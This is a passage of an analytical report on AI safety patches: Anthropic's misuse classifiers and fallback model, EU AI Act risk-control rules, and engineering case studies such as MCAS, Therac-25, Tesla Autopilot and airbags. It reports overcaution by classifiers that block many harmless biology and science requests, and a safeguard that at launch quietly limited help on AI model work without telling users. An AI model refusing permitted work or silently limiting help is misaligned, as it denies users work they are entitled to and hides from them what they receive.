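The figures differ because most people's sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, whereas the tests contain many science questions. A company that writes marketing copy could use Fable 5 for months without noticing the classifiers, but a biology laboratory would mostly be using Opus 4.8.

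None of these figures is an error rate, because they count harmless and harmful requests together. If, for example, 40 sessions in 1,000 trigger the classifiers and only one in 1,000 involves real misuse, at least 39 of the 40 triggers affect people who meant no harm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real split, and how to calculate it isn't obvious. The company chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a student's question about cells may be a false alarm to the student but a correct result for a classifier built to detect the subject.

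An assessor would also want to know what share of harmful requests the classifiers miss in real use. Tests with known harmful requests can estimate this, but only for requests like the ones in the test. The 5% figure doesn't measure this, since a filter could trigger in 5% of sessions and still miss most misuse.

### Which model answered?

The fallback to Opus 4.8 made Fable 5 difficult to evaluate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, then sort the tasks by model. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks, the switch could happen partway through a task.

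At launch, when one safeguard detected work on building frontier language models, it could limit the model's help without telling the user. Anthropic changed this within days, and by June 11 the revised system card described the safeguard as switching to an Opus model, as the other classifiers do.

Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score, which reflects what a user would receive. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 38 of every 93 correct answers on that test.

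Both GPQA scores are useful. The higher one reflects what users get from an app that switches models automatically, and the lower one reflects what API customers get if they haven't set up a fallback. Neither measures the underlying model's ability. Testing Mythos 5 would show that more clearly, but independent testers couldn't get access to it. A company that advertised the 93% without mentioning the fallback would be giving Fable 5 credit for another model's answers.

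Anthropic's data retention policy, which was meant to support the safety claim, also made one kind of outside check harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, and it said at launch that it hoped to narrow them. The company later suspended and then restored access to both models. The June figures for over-blocking and for the share of harmful requests stopped describe Fable 5 at launch, and neither may still apply to its successor, Fable 5.2. A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let more harmful ones through.

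### Filtering requests and promising the truth

A patch can support Anthropic's claim more easily than a promise of truthfulness. A classifier can often recognize a request about software exploits from its subject alone. But a false sentence in a hospital summary may look like a true one, and a checker can identify it only by comparing it with the patient's records. If those records are wrong or incomplete, the checker may still miss the error.

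The companies also differed in what they could do after detecting a problem. Anthropic could pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8, whose abilities it had already tested. Pieces Technologies had no comparable fallback that reliably produced true summaries. It could withhold a doubtful summary or ask a person to rewrite it, but either would reduce the time saved, which was the reason to buy the software.

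A biologist who gets an unnecessary refusal knows about it and can complain, so Anthropic gets a steady supply of evidence about over-blocking. A nurse who reads a fluent but false summary may never find out that it is wrong, so a low number of complaints would be poor support for the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised.

In one respect, though, a misuse filter faces a harder test. Hospital records aren't written to defeat the software that summarizes them, so a large random sample can give a fair estimate of the software's error rate. People who want to misuse a model will keep trying, and a single success could do more harm than thousands of wrong summaries. A low average failure rate therefore isn't enough, which is why Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its filter.

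Legal publishers, too, could defend a narrow promise about citations more easily than a promise that their answers are true. But a narrow claim can't support a broader one. Fable 5's classifiers don't screen for false statements, so a hospital that used the model to write summaries would still need separate evidence that the summaries were accurate.

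## Do safety rules prefer safer design to added protection?

Most safety rules prefer safer design to added protection. European law on machines and medical devices requires manufacturers to remove dangers through design if they can, add protection against any that remain, and only then rely on warnings. The EU's AI Act lists the same three kinds of measure but leaves out the words that put them in order, so it is unclear whether a provider may use a patch where a training fix would have worked. The answer depends partly on whether the patch counts as design.

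### Remove the blade, guard it or warn about it

Take a machine that cuts sheets of cardboard with a fast blade. The manufacturer could replace the blade with rollers that pull perforated sheets apart. It could keep the blade and put a guard over it, with a switch that stops the motor when somebody opens the guard. Or it could put a picture of a cut finger on the machine and advise buyers to train their staff.

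The hierarchy of risk control ranks safer design first, guards second, and warnings third. A manufacturer may combine all three, since a guarded blade still needs a warning for the person who changes it. But the manufacturer shouldn't use a guard to avoid a redesign, or a warning to avoid adding a guard.

ISO 12100, the main international standard on machine safety, describes the steps as inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, makes a similar order binding. Its Annex III, as reproduced by the safety publisher Certifico, requires manufacturers to apply the principles "in the order given", starting with inherently safe design. According to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), the Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

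Makers of medical devices face the same rule. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires them to choose solutions "in the following order of priority", beginning with safe design and manufacture. They must also tell users about any risk that remains.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued for safer design in chemical plants in the late 1970s, a few years after the explosion at Flixborough in England. Engineers usually responded to a dangerous chemical by adding alarms and automatic shutdown systems. Kletz thought they should first ask why the plant held so much of it, and summed up his argument as "What you don't have, can't leak". A plant can use a smaller reactor, a safer chemical, or the same chemical at a lower temperature. He added that such plants could be cheaper, because smaller equipment costs less and needs less protection.

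Under a related principle in American product-liability law, a warning doesn't excuse a design that could reasonably have been safer. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a summary of the law that many courts follow, gives the example of a worker who slips on the back of a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the compactor. Although the truck had a large red warning, the worker can still argue that the design was defective, because a warning can't stop someone from losing their balance and a guard might have protected him.

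In that example, the safer design is a guard. The American principle therefore ranks redesign and guards above warnings, but it doesn't rank redesign above guards. If a court treated a chatbot as a product, it might well regard an output filter as part of the design. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't necessarily excuse a company for leaving the filter out.

### Why design comes first

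ISO 12100 puts safer design ahead of guards and instructions, based on experience. Safety that comes from the machine's own characteristics is likely to last, whereas even a good guard can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. A worker who has to clear ten jams a day has a reason to tie the guard open. The guard's switch also wears out, so somebody has to keep testing it for as long as the machine is in use, whereas a machine without a blade doesn't need the guard at all.

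Inference-time patches share these weaknesses, but a training fix only reduces the hazard, much as a slower blade does less harm when the guard is open but can still cut. The models that OpenAI trained to abstain still gave many wrong answers. Later training can also undo such gains, so a training fix needs new tests after each change to the weights.

Kletz's advice would lead to a product that generates less text. A warranty assistant could find the relevant clause and display it word for word. It might still show the wrong clause, but it couldn't invent a two-year guarantee. That would be inherently safer than a chatbot that writes its own answers, even though it needs no further training. It would also be less useful, since customers would have to work out for themselves how the clause applies to them.

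### Where the preference stops

Some hazards can't be removed because the product needs them to work. A bread slicer, for example, needs a blade. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives a medical example from guidance by ISO, the international standards body. An electrosurgical unit uses electric current in operations. Lowering its power below the effective level would reduce one risk, but the device would no longer work. The medical device rules therefore require manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

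Training a language model to decline nearly every question can make it useless in the same way. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem with Mythos 5, because defenders also wanted its skill at finding software flaws.

Redesign can also create new hazards. Replacing the cardboard machine's blade with a laser would remove the risk of losing a finger to the blade, but the laser could start a fire or damage someone's eyes. Training can have similar side effects, and the small rise in ChatGPT's wrong answers after its October 2025 update may have been one.

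Cost is the most disputed limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that in 2010 the European Commission objected to a standard that let makers of medical devices weigh the cost of reducing a risk. The Commission insisted that they reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced a risk enough. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so manufacturers may have continued to make these trade-offs but hidden them.

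Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a test that engineers already use, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, a company may generally skip a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose retraining a model would cost €1 million and prevent harm worth €500,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would not justify retraining, but the stricter test could still require it, because a cost twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. How the law treats cost matters a great deal for AI because a new system prompt costs almost nothing, while further training can be expensive.

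### What Article 9(5) requires

Article 9 of the AI Act covers risk management for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The article would not normally apply to a shop's warranty assistant. The wording below comes from the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

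Article 9(5) first requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". A recruitment tool that rarely invents qualifications but often rejects people because of their age would fail, even if its average looked good. The clause doesn't specify who judges this. In practice, the provider, which has a product to sell, makes the first assessment of how much risk is acceptable.

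Point (a) requires providers to eliminate or reduce identified risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". It therefore covers both how far providers must reduce risk and how they must do it. A provider that could feasibly make its system safer by design hasn't met point (a), even if the system is already fairly safe.

Point (b) adds, where appropriate, "mitigation and control measures addressing risks that cannot be eliminated". No known training method eliminates false statements from a general-purpose language model, so a provider will nearly always have a reason to add a check or filter.

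Point (c) covers information and, where appropriate, training for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Providers must consider how much technical knowledge a deployer is likely to have. A warning that a hospital's data team would understand might not help a small recruitment agency.

### Whether the article imposes an order

The table compares the article with its first draft and with the two older laws.

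| Text | Words that introduce the list | How far design must go |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | "in the order given" | eliminate hazards or, if impossible, minimize risks |
| Medical Device Regulation | "in the following order of priority" | as far as possible |
| AI Act, Commission's 2021 proposal | "the following shall be ensured" | as far as possible |
| AI Act, final text | "the following shall be ensured" | as far as technically feasible |

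*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), published by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, states that Article 9 sets no priority among the measures. The drafting history supports this reading. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the Commission's proposal closely followed the medical device rules, so the drafters had an explicit order they could have copied and didn't. But the drafters also left out the rule on balancing benefit and risk, and the two scholars could find no clear reason for that, so the missing order could be an oversight too.

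The best argument that point (a) comes before point (b) is the phrase "risks that cannot be eliminated" in point (b). A provider can't know which risks those are until it has tried to eliminate them, as point (a) describes. The laws on machinery and medical devices use almost the same phrase for their second step. However, those laws also state the order, so their drafters evidently didn't think the phrase was enough on its own.

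Suppose a recruitment tool invents a qualification in 10% of its summaries. Retraining would cut that to 4%, while an answer check that catches four in five errors would, on its own, cut it to 2%, which the provider considers acceptable. If the article sets no priority, the provider might argue that it can add the check and stop there. If the article puts design first, the provider has to retrain the model and then add the check, which would leave 0.8% if the check still caught four in five errors.

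Retraining might not lower the final error rate, which would stay at 2% if retraining removed only errors that the check would have caught anyway. But whenever the check was down, applicants would face an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. A slower blade under a guard is preferable for the same reason, since it does less harm if the guard fails.

The argument about order probably matters less than it seems, because point (a) alone requires providers to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible. A provider that skips a feasible training fix therefore has a problem under point (a), whatever it does under point (b). VDE reaches a similar conclusion. It finds no priority in the article, but says that only providers who consistently apply the hierarchy can bring legally compliant systems to market.

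For some products, older laws explicitly put safer design before added protection. An AI system that is also a medical device has to meet the Medical Device Regulation, which sets this order, as well as any AI rules that apply. AI used in machinery is moving under the Machinery Regulation, which is just as explicit.

### How the final text became softer

The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", a phrase that had already caused trouble for medical devices. The European Parliament wanted "as far as technically feasible", and the final text uses that wording. The change helps providers because a measure can be possible in theory but beyond current techniques. It also avoids a phrase that the Commission had tended to interpret strictly.

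But "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost either. Parliament had also wanted providers to judge "reasonably" whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which would have let them consider cost, but the final version of that requirement omits the word. Providers can still point to paragraph 3, which limits the article to risks they can "reasonably" reduce, and paragraph 4, which mentions an "appropriate balance". They could use both to argue that they needn't spend €1 million on a tiny improvement, but it's uncertain whether a court would agree.

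The final version is weaker in two smaller ways. It covers the "relevant" remaining risk from each hazard, while the proposal covered "any" remaining risk. It also drops a sentence that required providers to tell users about those risks, leaving that to the Act's general rules on information.

Providers also have more time. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay, and it did not change the wording of Article 9. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's memo, explains that the new dates hold even if the standards still aren't ready.

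### The draft standard

One of those standards may restore the missing order. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, has a clause titled "Hierarchy of risk control", which includes a part on how to apply the hierarchy. VDE's summary lists the usual three steps, with inherently safe design first.

The free sample stops well before the clause, and the full draft costs at least €173.40 from the German standards institute, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). VDE published its summary in February 2026, three months before the May draft, so the details may have changed since. The public contents list doesn't show how the clause classifies filters and other software around a model, which would be the most useful detail.

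The draft is still going through public comment and revision. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), accepted comments until 9 July, and DIN until 11 November. iTeh's catalog page *AI Risk Management* gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, though this work has already missed several deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by then.

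Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain. If the final standard keeps the hierarchy, most providers will probably follow it, whether or not Article 9(5) itself requires them to.

Even then, the standard won't define how safe a system must be. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. Two makers of recruitment tools could both prioritize safer design over added protection, with one accepting a 1% error rate and the other 5%.

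### The case for calling a patch "design"

Point (a) refers to the design and development of the "AI system", which includes more than its model. A provider of a high-risk product could therefore argue that a decoding rule is part of the design, because its engineers choose the rule during development, test it and ship it with the product. A language model also can't produce text without some decoding rule, so choosing between greedy decoding and sampling seems to be a design decision.

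ISO 12100 treats certain choices about a machine's control system, such as how the machine starts and stops, as inherently safe design. A decoding rule has a similar role in a language model, since it turns the network's scores into words. By analogy, the standard gives some support for treating the choice of decoding rule as inherently safe design too.

The provider can also argue from paragraph 3 of Article 9, which limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's "development or design" or through technical information. It doesn't mention protective measures separately. If filters and checks weren't part of development or design, the article wouldn't cover a risk that only a filter could reduce. The drafters can hardly have intended that, so "design" in paragraph 3 must be broad enough to include filters.

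But "design" can't be that broad in paragraph 5. If every part of the system counted as design under point (a), hardly anything would be left for the "mitigation and control measures" in point (b).

### The case for calling it a guard

An assessor who looks at the model would start with the source of the error. A model that assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one still does so after the provider adds contrastive decoding. The patch shields the user from that fault, as a guard shields a worker's hand from a blade. If somebody switches the patch off, the fault reaches the user again.

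A patch isn't necessarily design just because it is part of the system. The manufacturer of a cardboard cutter designs and tests the machine's guard and ships it with the product, but ISO 12100 still classifies the guard as safeguarding. If a provider could call its output filter "design" because the filter is part of the system, the same would be true of every machine guard, and the hierarchy would no longer have a separate second step.

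A more useful test is to ask what remains when someone removes the measure. Without an output filter, the product still runs and its original fault is fully exposed, so the filter is clearly a guard. Contrastive decoding is nearly as clearly a guard, because it adds a second run to a product that already works without it. Greedy decoding looks much more like design, because removing it means replacing it with another decoding rule.

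The same retrieval software could be part of the design in one product and added protection in another. An assistant that answers questions about a company's private documents can't work without search, and its engineers built the rest of the product around it. If a provider adds web search to a general chatbot to reduce false statements, the chatbot still works without it and goes back to its old error rate when the search fails.

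A weakness of the test is that providers can influence its result. A company could build its product so that nothing works without the answer check, and then call the check part of the design rather than added protection. But such a product would stop when the check failed, instead of giving users unchecked answers. That would make the product safer, so an assessor needn't mind much if a provider games the test in this way.

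### What EU law suggests so far

The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system isn't meant for this purpose can avoid the ban by having adequate safeguards, whether or not they change the model's weights. The explanatory text lists "refusal training", filters and "runtime prompt guardrails" among its examples, without ranking them. The safeguards must meet the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

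This is some evidence that EU lawmakers judge measures by their results and treat a training fix as one safeguard among several. The evidence is limited because it concerns a single ban, and Article 9 is unchanged.

Calling a patch "design" also has a drawback for providers. Under the European Union's amended rules, most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. A provider that counts its decoding rule or answer check as design under Article 9(5) will find it harder to claim that replacing it isn't a design change. Replacing the patch could then require the provider to bring an older product into full compliance.

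Even if patches and training fixes both count as design, a provider still has to consider training. Point (a) would apply to both, and the provider would have to go as far as is technically feasible with the two together, so an assessor could still ask why it had stopped at the patch.

Feasibility depends on who the provider is. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be unable to retrain it, but point (a) can still require more than patches, because choosing the model was also a design decision. If a comparable model on the market made half as many false statements, the firm could have reduced the risk by design without training anything, and an assessor would be right to ask why it hadn't.

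## What happened when other industries relied on added protection?

The US road safety regulator estimates that airbags have saved more than 50,000 lives. Flight software that Boeing added to its 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both were added protection, so a company that wants to base a safety claim on a patch needs to know why one helped and the other did harm. These two cases, together with a radiation machine and Tesla's driver-assistance software, suggest that the result depends mostly on whether the protection can fail along with the thing it guards, and whether anyone checks that it works once it is in use.

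### Boeing's flight software

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engines produced lift, and the pilot's control column became lighter, although certification rules require it to get heavier. Boeing corrected this with software instead of reshaping the aircraft. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes MCAS as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles. MCAS changed how the aircraft behaved without changing the airframe, much as contrastive decoding changes a model's output without changing its weights.

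MCAS relied on a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this was acceptable because Boeing's analysis had rated a false activation as "major", one class below "hazardous". The "major" class allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure, which would bring down the aircraft, is once in a billion hours, so Boeing's rating allowed MCAS to fail 10,000 times as often.

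Boeing based that rating on the assumption that a crew would recognize a false activation within seconds and switch off the motor that moves the tail. According to FlightGlobal, it initially defended the design on those grounds. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty vane, which also sets off several other warnings. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

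After the early analysis, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds, where the software could move the tail about four times as far. Some of the FAA engineers who worked on certification didn't know about the change.

In October 2018 a faulty vane triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA first ordered a change to the flight manual, an order that its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) later replaced. Instructions like these are the weakest kind of measure in the hierarchy of risk control. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

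An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people in March 2019. The crew switched off the tail motor, as the instructions required, but couldn't move the tail by hand and switched the motor back on. Regulators grounded the aircraft that month. Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020) reports that the House committee's majority blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

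The fix that the FAA accepted in November 2020 kept MCAS (FAA, 2020). The software now compares the two vanes and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. With only two readings, it can't tell which vane is wrong, but it doesn't need to because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union's aviation regulator, reported that flight tests had found the aircraft stable with MCAS off. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time it triggers (Aviation Today, 2020), and a previously optional warning about disagreeing vanes became mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that pilots had to practice MCAS failures in a simulator.

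The regulators accepted a patch instead of requiring a new airframe. They did so once a crew could handle the aircraft if the patch failed. An AI assistant could meet the same standard if it stops answering when the check on its answers stops working.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with a beam of either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a metal target on a rotating turntable. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of position, it hit the patient directly.

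An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits that blocked the beam when the turntable was in the wrong place. AECL left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and trusted the software to check the position. Its 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. The analysis didn't justify either number. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, at least three of them fatal.

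Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, the software missed part of the correction and fired the wrong beam. Both patients received roughly 100 times the intended dose. A different error caused the last accident. The software used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and it skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was at zero.

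AECL had announced a fix before the overdoses in Tyler in the spring of 1986. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed the switches and the related software, and told users that the new arrangement was at least 100,000 times safer.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the one behind the Tyler deaths. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because both machines had the fault and only one had the guard. It counts against the idea that a provider should always trust a well-built core over an added check. A company that trained its model not to hallucinate and then removed the answer check to save money would be repeating AECL's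 decision to leave those interlocks off the Therac-25.

But the kind of guard mattered. In 1987 AECL added a circuit that measured the radiation and cut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner call this "an independent safety mechanism". Because it responded to the radiation itself, it could work no matter which of the many possible faults had caused the overdose. Another software check that read the same turntable position could have repeated the original mistake.

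Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup may look separate on a diagram but still share a fault with the system it protects. Leveson also points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so what outsiders know about AECL's software development and quality control is incomplete.

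### Two million updated Teslas

Tesla's Autopilot both steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The danger is that drivers stop paying attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

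For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 where it was at least ten. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which the car tested mainly by sensing hands on the wheel. Drivers could pass that test without paying attention to the road, so it was a poor measure of engagement.

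In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to install a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- larger and more prominent warnings on two models;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
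- an optional setting that makes it harder to cancel the steering by accident and not notice.

The update still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, where its requirements for driver attention had been a particular concern. Blocking it there would have been closer to safer design. Most of the update was meant to make drivers more attentive, although they had already shown that they might not be.

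NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, but opened a new one into whether the update worked. By then it had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across all three main crash types it had studied. Its testers found that, with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off while driving. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

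Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed. NHTSA's earlier figures include 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or 18 a month, while 20 crashes in four and a half months is fewer than five a month. The drop might be a real improvement, or it might reflect slow reporting or the 20 being a preliminary count limited to cars with the update installed. Neither figure is a crash rate, because neither accounts for how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that distance, week by week.

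Tesla's own crash data was incomplete because the company mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that were aimed at some of the same crashes, and it had adjusted the recall's new monitoring after installing it. If crashes fell, it would be hard to tell which change caused the drop.

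The new investigation was apparently still open in October 2025, when CBT News listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a finding since. By the end of 2025, almost 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla can therefore claim it delivered the fix, but the public still doesn't know how much the fix reduced crashes.

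A product may be withdrawn before anyone learns whether its added protection works. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled consumers, and Tesla dropped Autopilot in the US the next month (Electrek, 2026). The change applies only to new cars, so existing owners keep the software (Auto Connected Car News, *RIP Telsa AutoPilot*, 2026).

NHTSA doesn't treat every software fix with the same suspicion. In April 2026 it closed a separate investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency knew of about 100 crashes, mainly at low speed and none causing injuries. A fix for a feature that occasionally causes minor damage needs less proof than a fix for one that can hit a truck at highway speed.

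### Airbags

An airbag protects a driver by inflating between them and the steering wheel in less than a twentieth of a second. The crash still happens and the wheel is just as hard, but NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the US from 1987 to 2017.

The estimate has a sound basis because, for several years, many cars had an airbag for the driver but none for the front passenger. Researchers could compare the death rates of drivers and front passengers in the same kinds of crash, in cars with and without a driver's airbag. They could also compare frontal crashes, where the airbag should help, with crashes from other directions, where it mostly shouldn't. These comparisons served as a placebo control because the cars and the people who chose them were otherwise much the same.

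Airbags work best as an addition to seat belts. According to NHTSA, a belt alone halves the risk of death in a frontal crash, an airbag alone cuts it by 34%, and the two together cut it by 61%. The airbag therefore removes only 22% of the risk that remains with a belt, compared with 34% of the risk without one, because the belt already saves some of the people the airbag could have saved. Similarly, OpenAI's action check for its agents stopped a smaller share of failures once training had removed most of them.

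Early airbags also killed people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and over 90% of those were children and infants. Many were unbelted or in rear-facing child seats that put their heads close to the airbag. Short drivers who sat close to the wheel were also at risk.

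The safety test contributed to this. It used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. An airbag has to inflate very forcefully to catch such a person in time, and that force could break a child's neck. The airbags passed the test and reduced deaths overall, but they put one group in greater danger, in crashes its members would otherwise have survived. An average error rate can hide the same problem in an AI product. A patch that makes most answers more accurate could still make answers worse in one language or for one group of patients.

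NHTSA required clearer warning labels, and in 1997 it allowed manufacturers to use less forceful airbags. From 1998 it let some owners install a switch to turn an airbag off. In 2000 it required airbags that also protect smaller people, with tests using dummies of infants, young children and small women. Manufacturers could meet the rule with sensors that keep the passenger airbag from inflating when a child is in the seat, or with airbags that inflate more gently. The requirement took effect in stages from 2003 to 2006. Nearly 90% of the deaths the Institute counted happened in vehicles made before 1998, so the less forceful airbags and the campaign to move children to the back seat seem to have helped a great deal.

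### What made the difference

A protection's independence from the original failure explains more of these outcomes than any other factor. An airbag responds to the car's sudden deceleration, so it still works when the driver is asleep. The Therac-20's interlocks worked regardless of what the software did. MCAS relied on a single vane, and its backup was a crew already dealing with false alarms from the same vane. Tesla's warnings depended on the driver to respond, but the driver's inattention was the original problem. For an AI product, looking up a citation in a court database is fairly independent of the model that wrote it, much more so than asking the same model whether the citation is real.

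A failure rate is useful only if somebody has measured it. AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion and Boeing's formal hazard class were worse than no estimate, because they gave people a reason to stop looking for faults. NHTSA, by contrast, based its airbag estimate on actual crashes. The severe error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals looks uncomfortably like AECL's figure.

Boeing tested pilots on a simulated MCAS failure without the accompanying alarms, which made the test too easy. The makers of early airbags used dummies modeled on an average man, which couldn't show what an airbag would do to a child. NHTSA's questions to Tesla show what a better test would involve. The agency asked whether the company had tested each part of the update on human drivers, and what reduction in crashes it had predicted and observed. An auditor could ask an AI provider the same questions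 about a new system prompt or filter, measuring false answers instead of crashes.

Protection that works at first can still fail later, and airbags needed attention long after the 2000 rule. The Japanese supplier Takata used a propellant that broke down after years of heat and humidity, and some airbags exploded and sprayed metal fragments at drivers and passengers. No test at the time of approval was likely to find this fault, because it takes ten years to develop. At least 28 people in the US have died, and manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of the airbags. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into burns from side airbags after only 12 reports.

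Following up can also quickly show that a fix isn't working. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that had stopped for children. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to CBT News, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo may well have retrained its driving model in that update, so the case is not a warning about patches specifically.

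### Where language models are different

Engineers could list most of the ways a vane on a 737 might fail. It might read too high or too low, or stop working. The software only has to check whether two readings disagree. A language model's faults can't be listed this way, as the variety of errors in the legal research tools showed. A new question may produce a mistake nobody has seen, so the measured failure rate of a patch is only an average over the questions in the test.

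AI providers also have no equivalent of a radiation meter for false statements. AECL's circuit could protect patients from faults its engineers had never imagined, because every overdose shows up as too much radiation. False statements share no such sign, so an answer check depends on its sources. A provider can get closer to AECL's circuit for some narrow outputs. If an assistant recommends drug doses, a simple program could block any dose above the legal maximum, whatever had gone wrong in the model. But it would miss a dose within the limit that was wrong for the patient.

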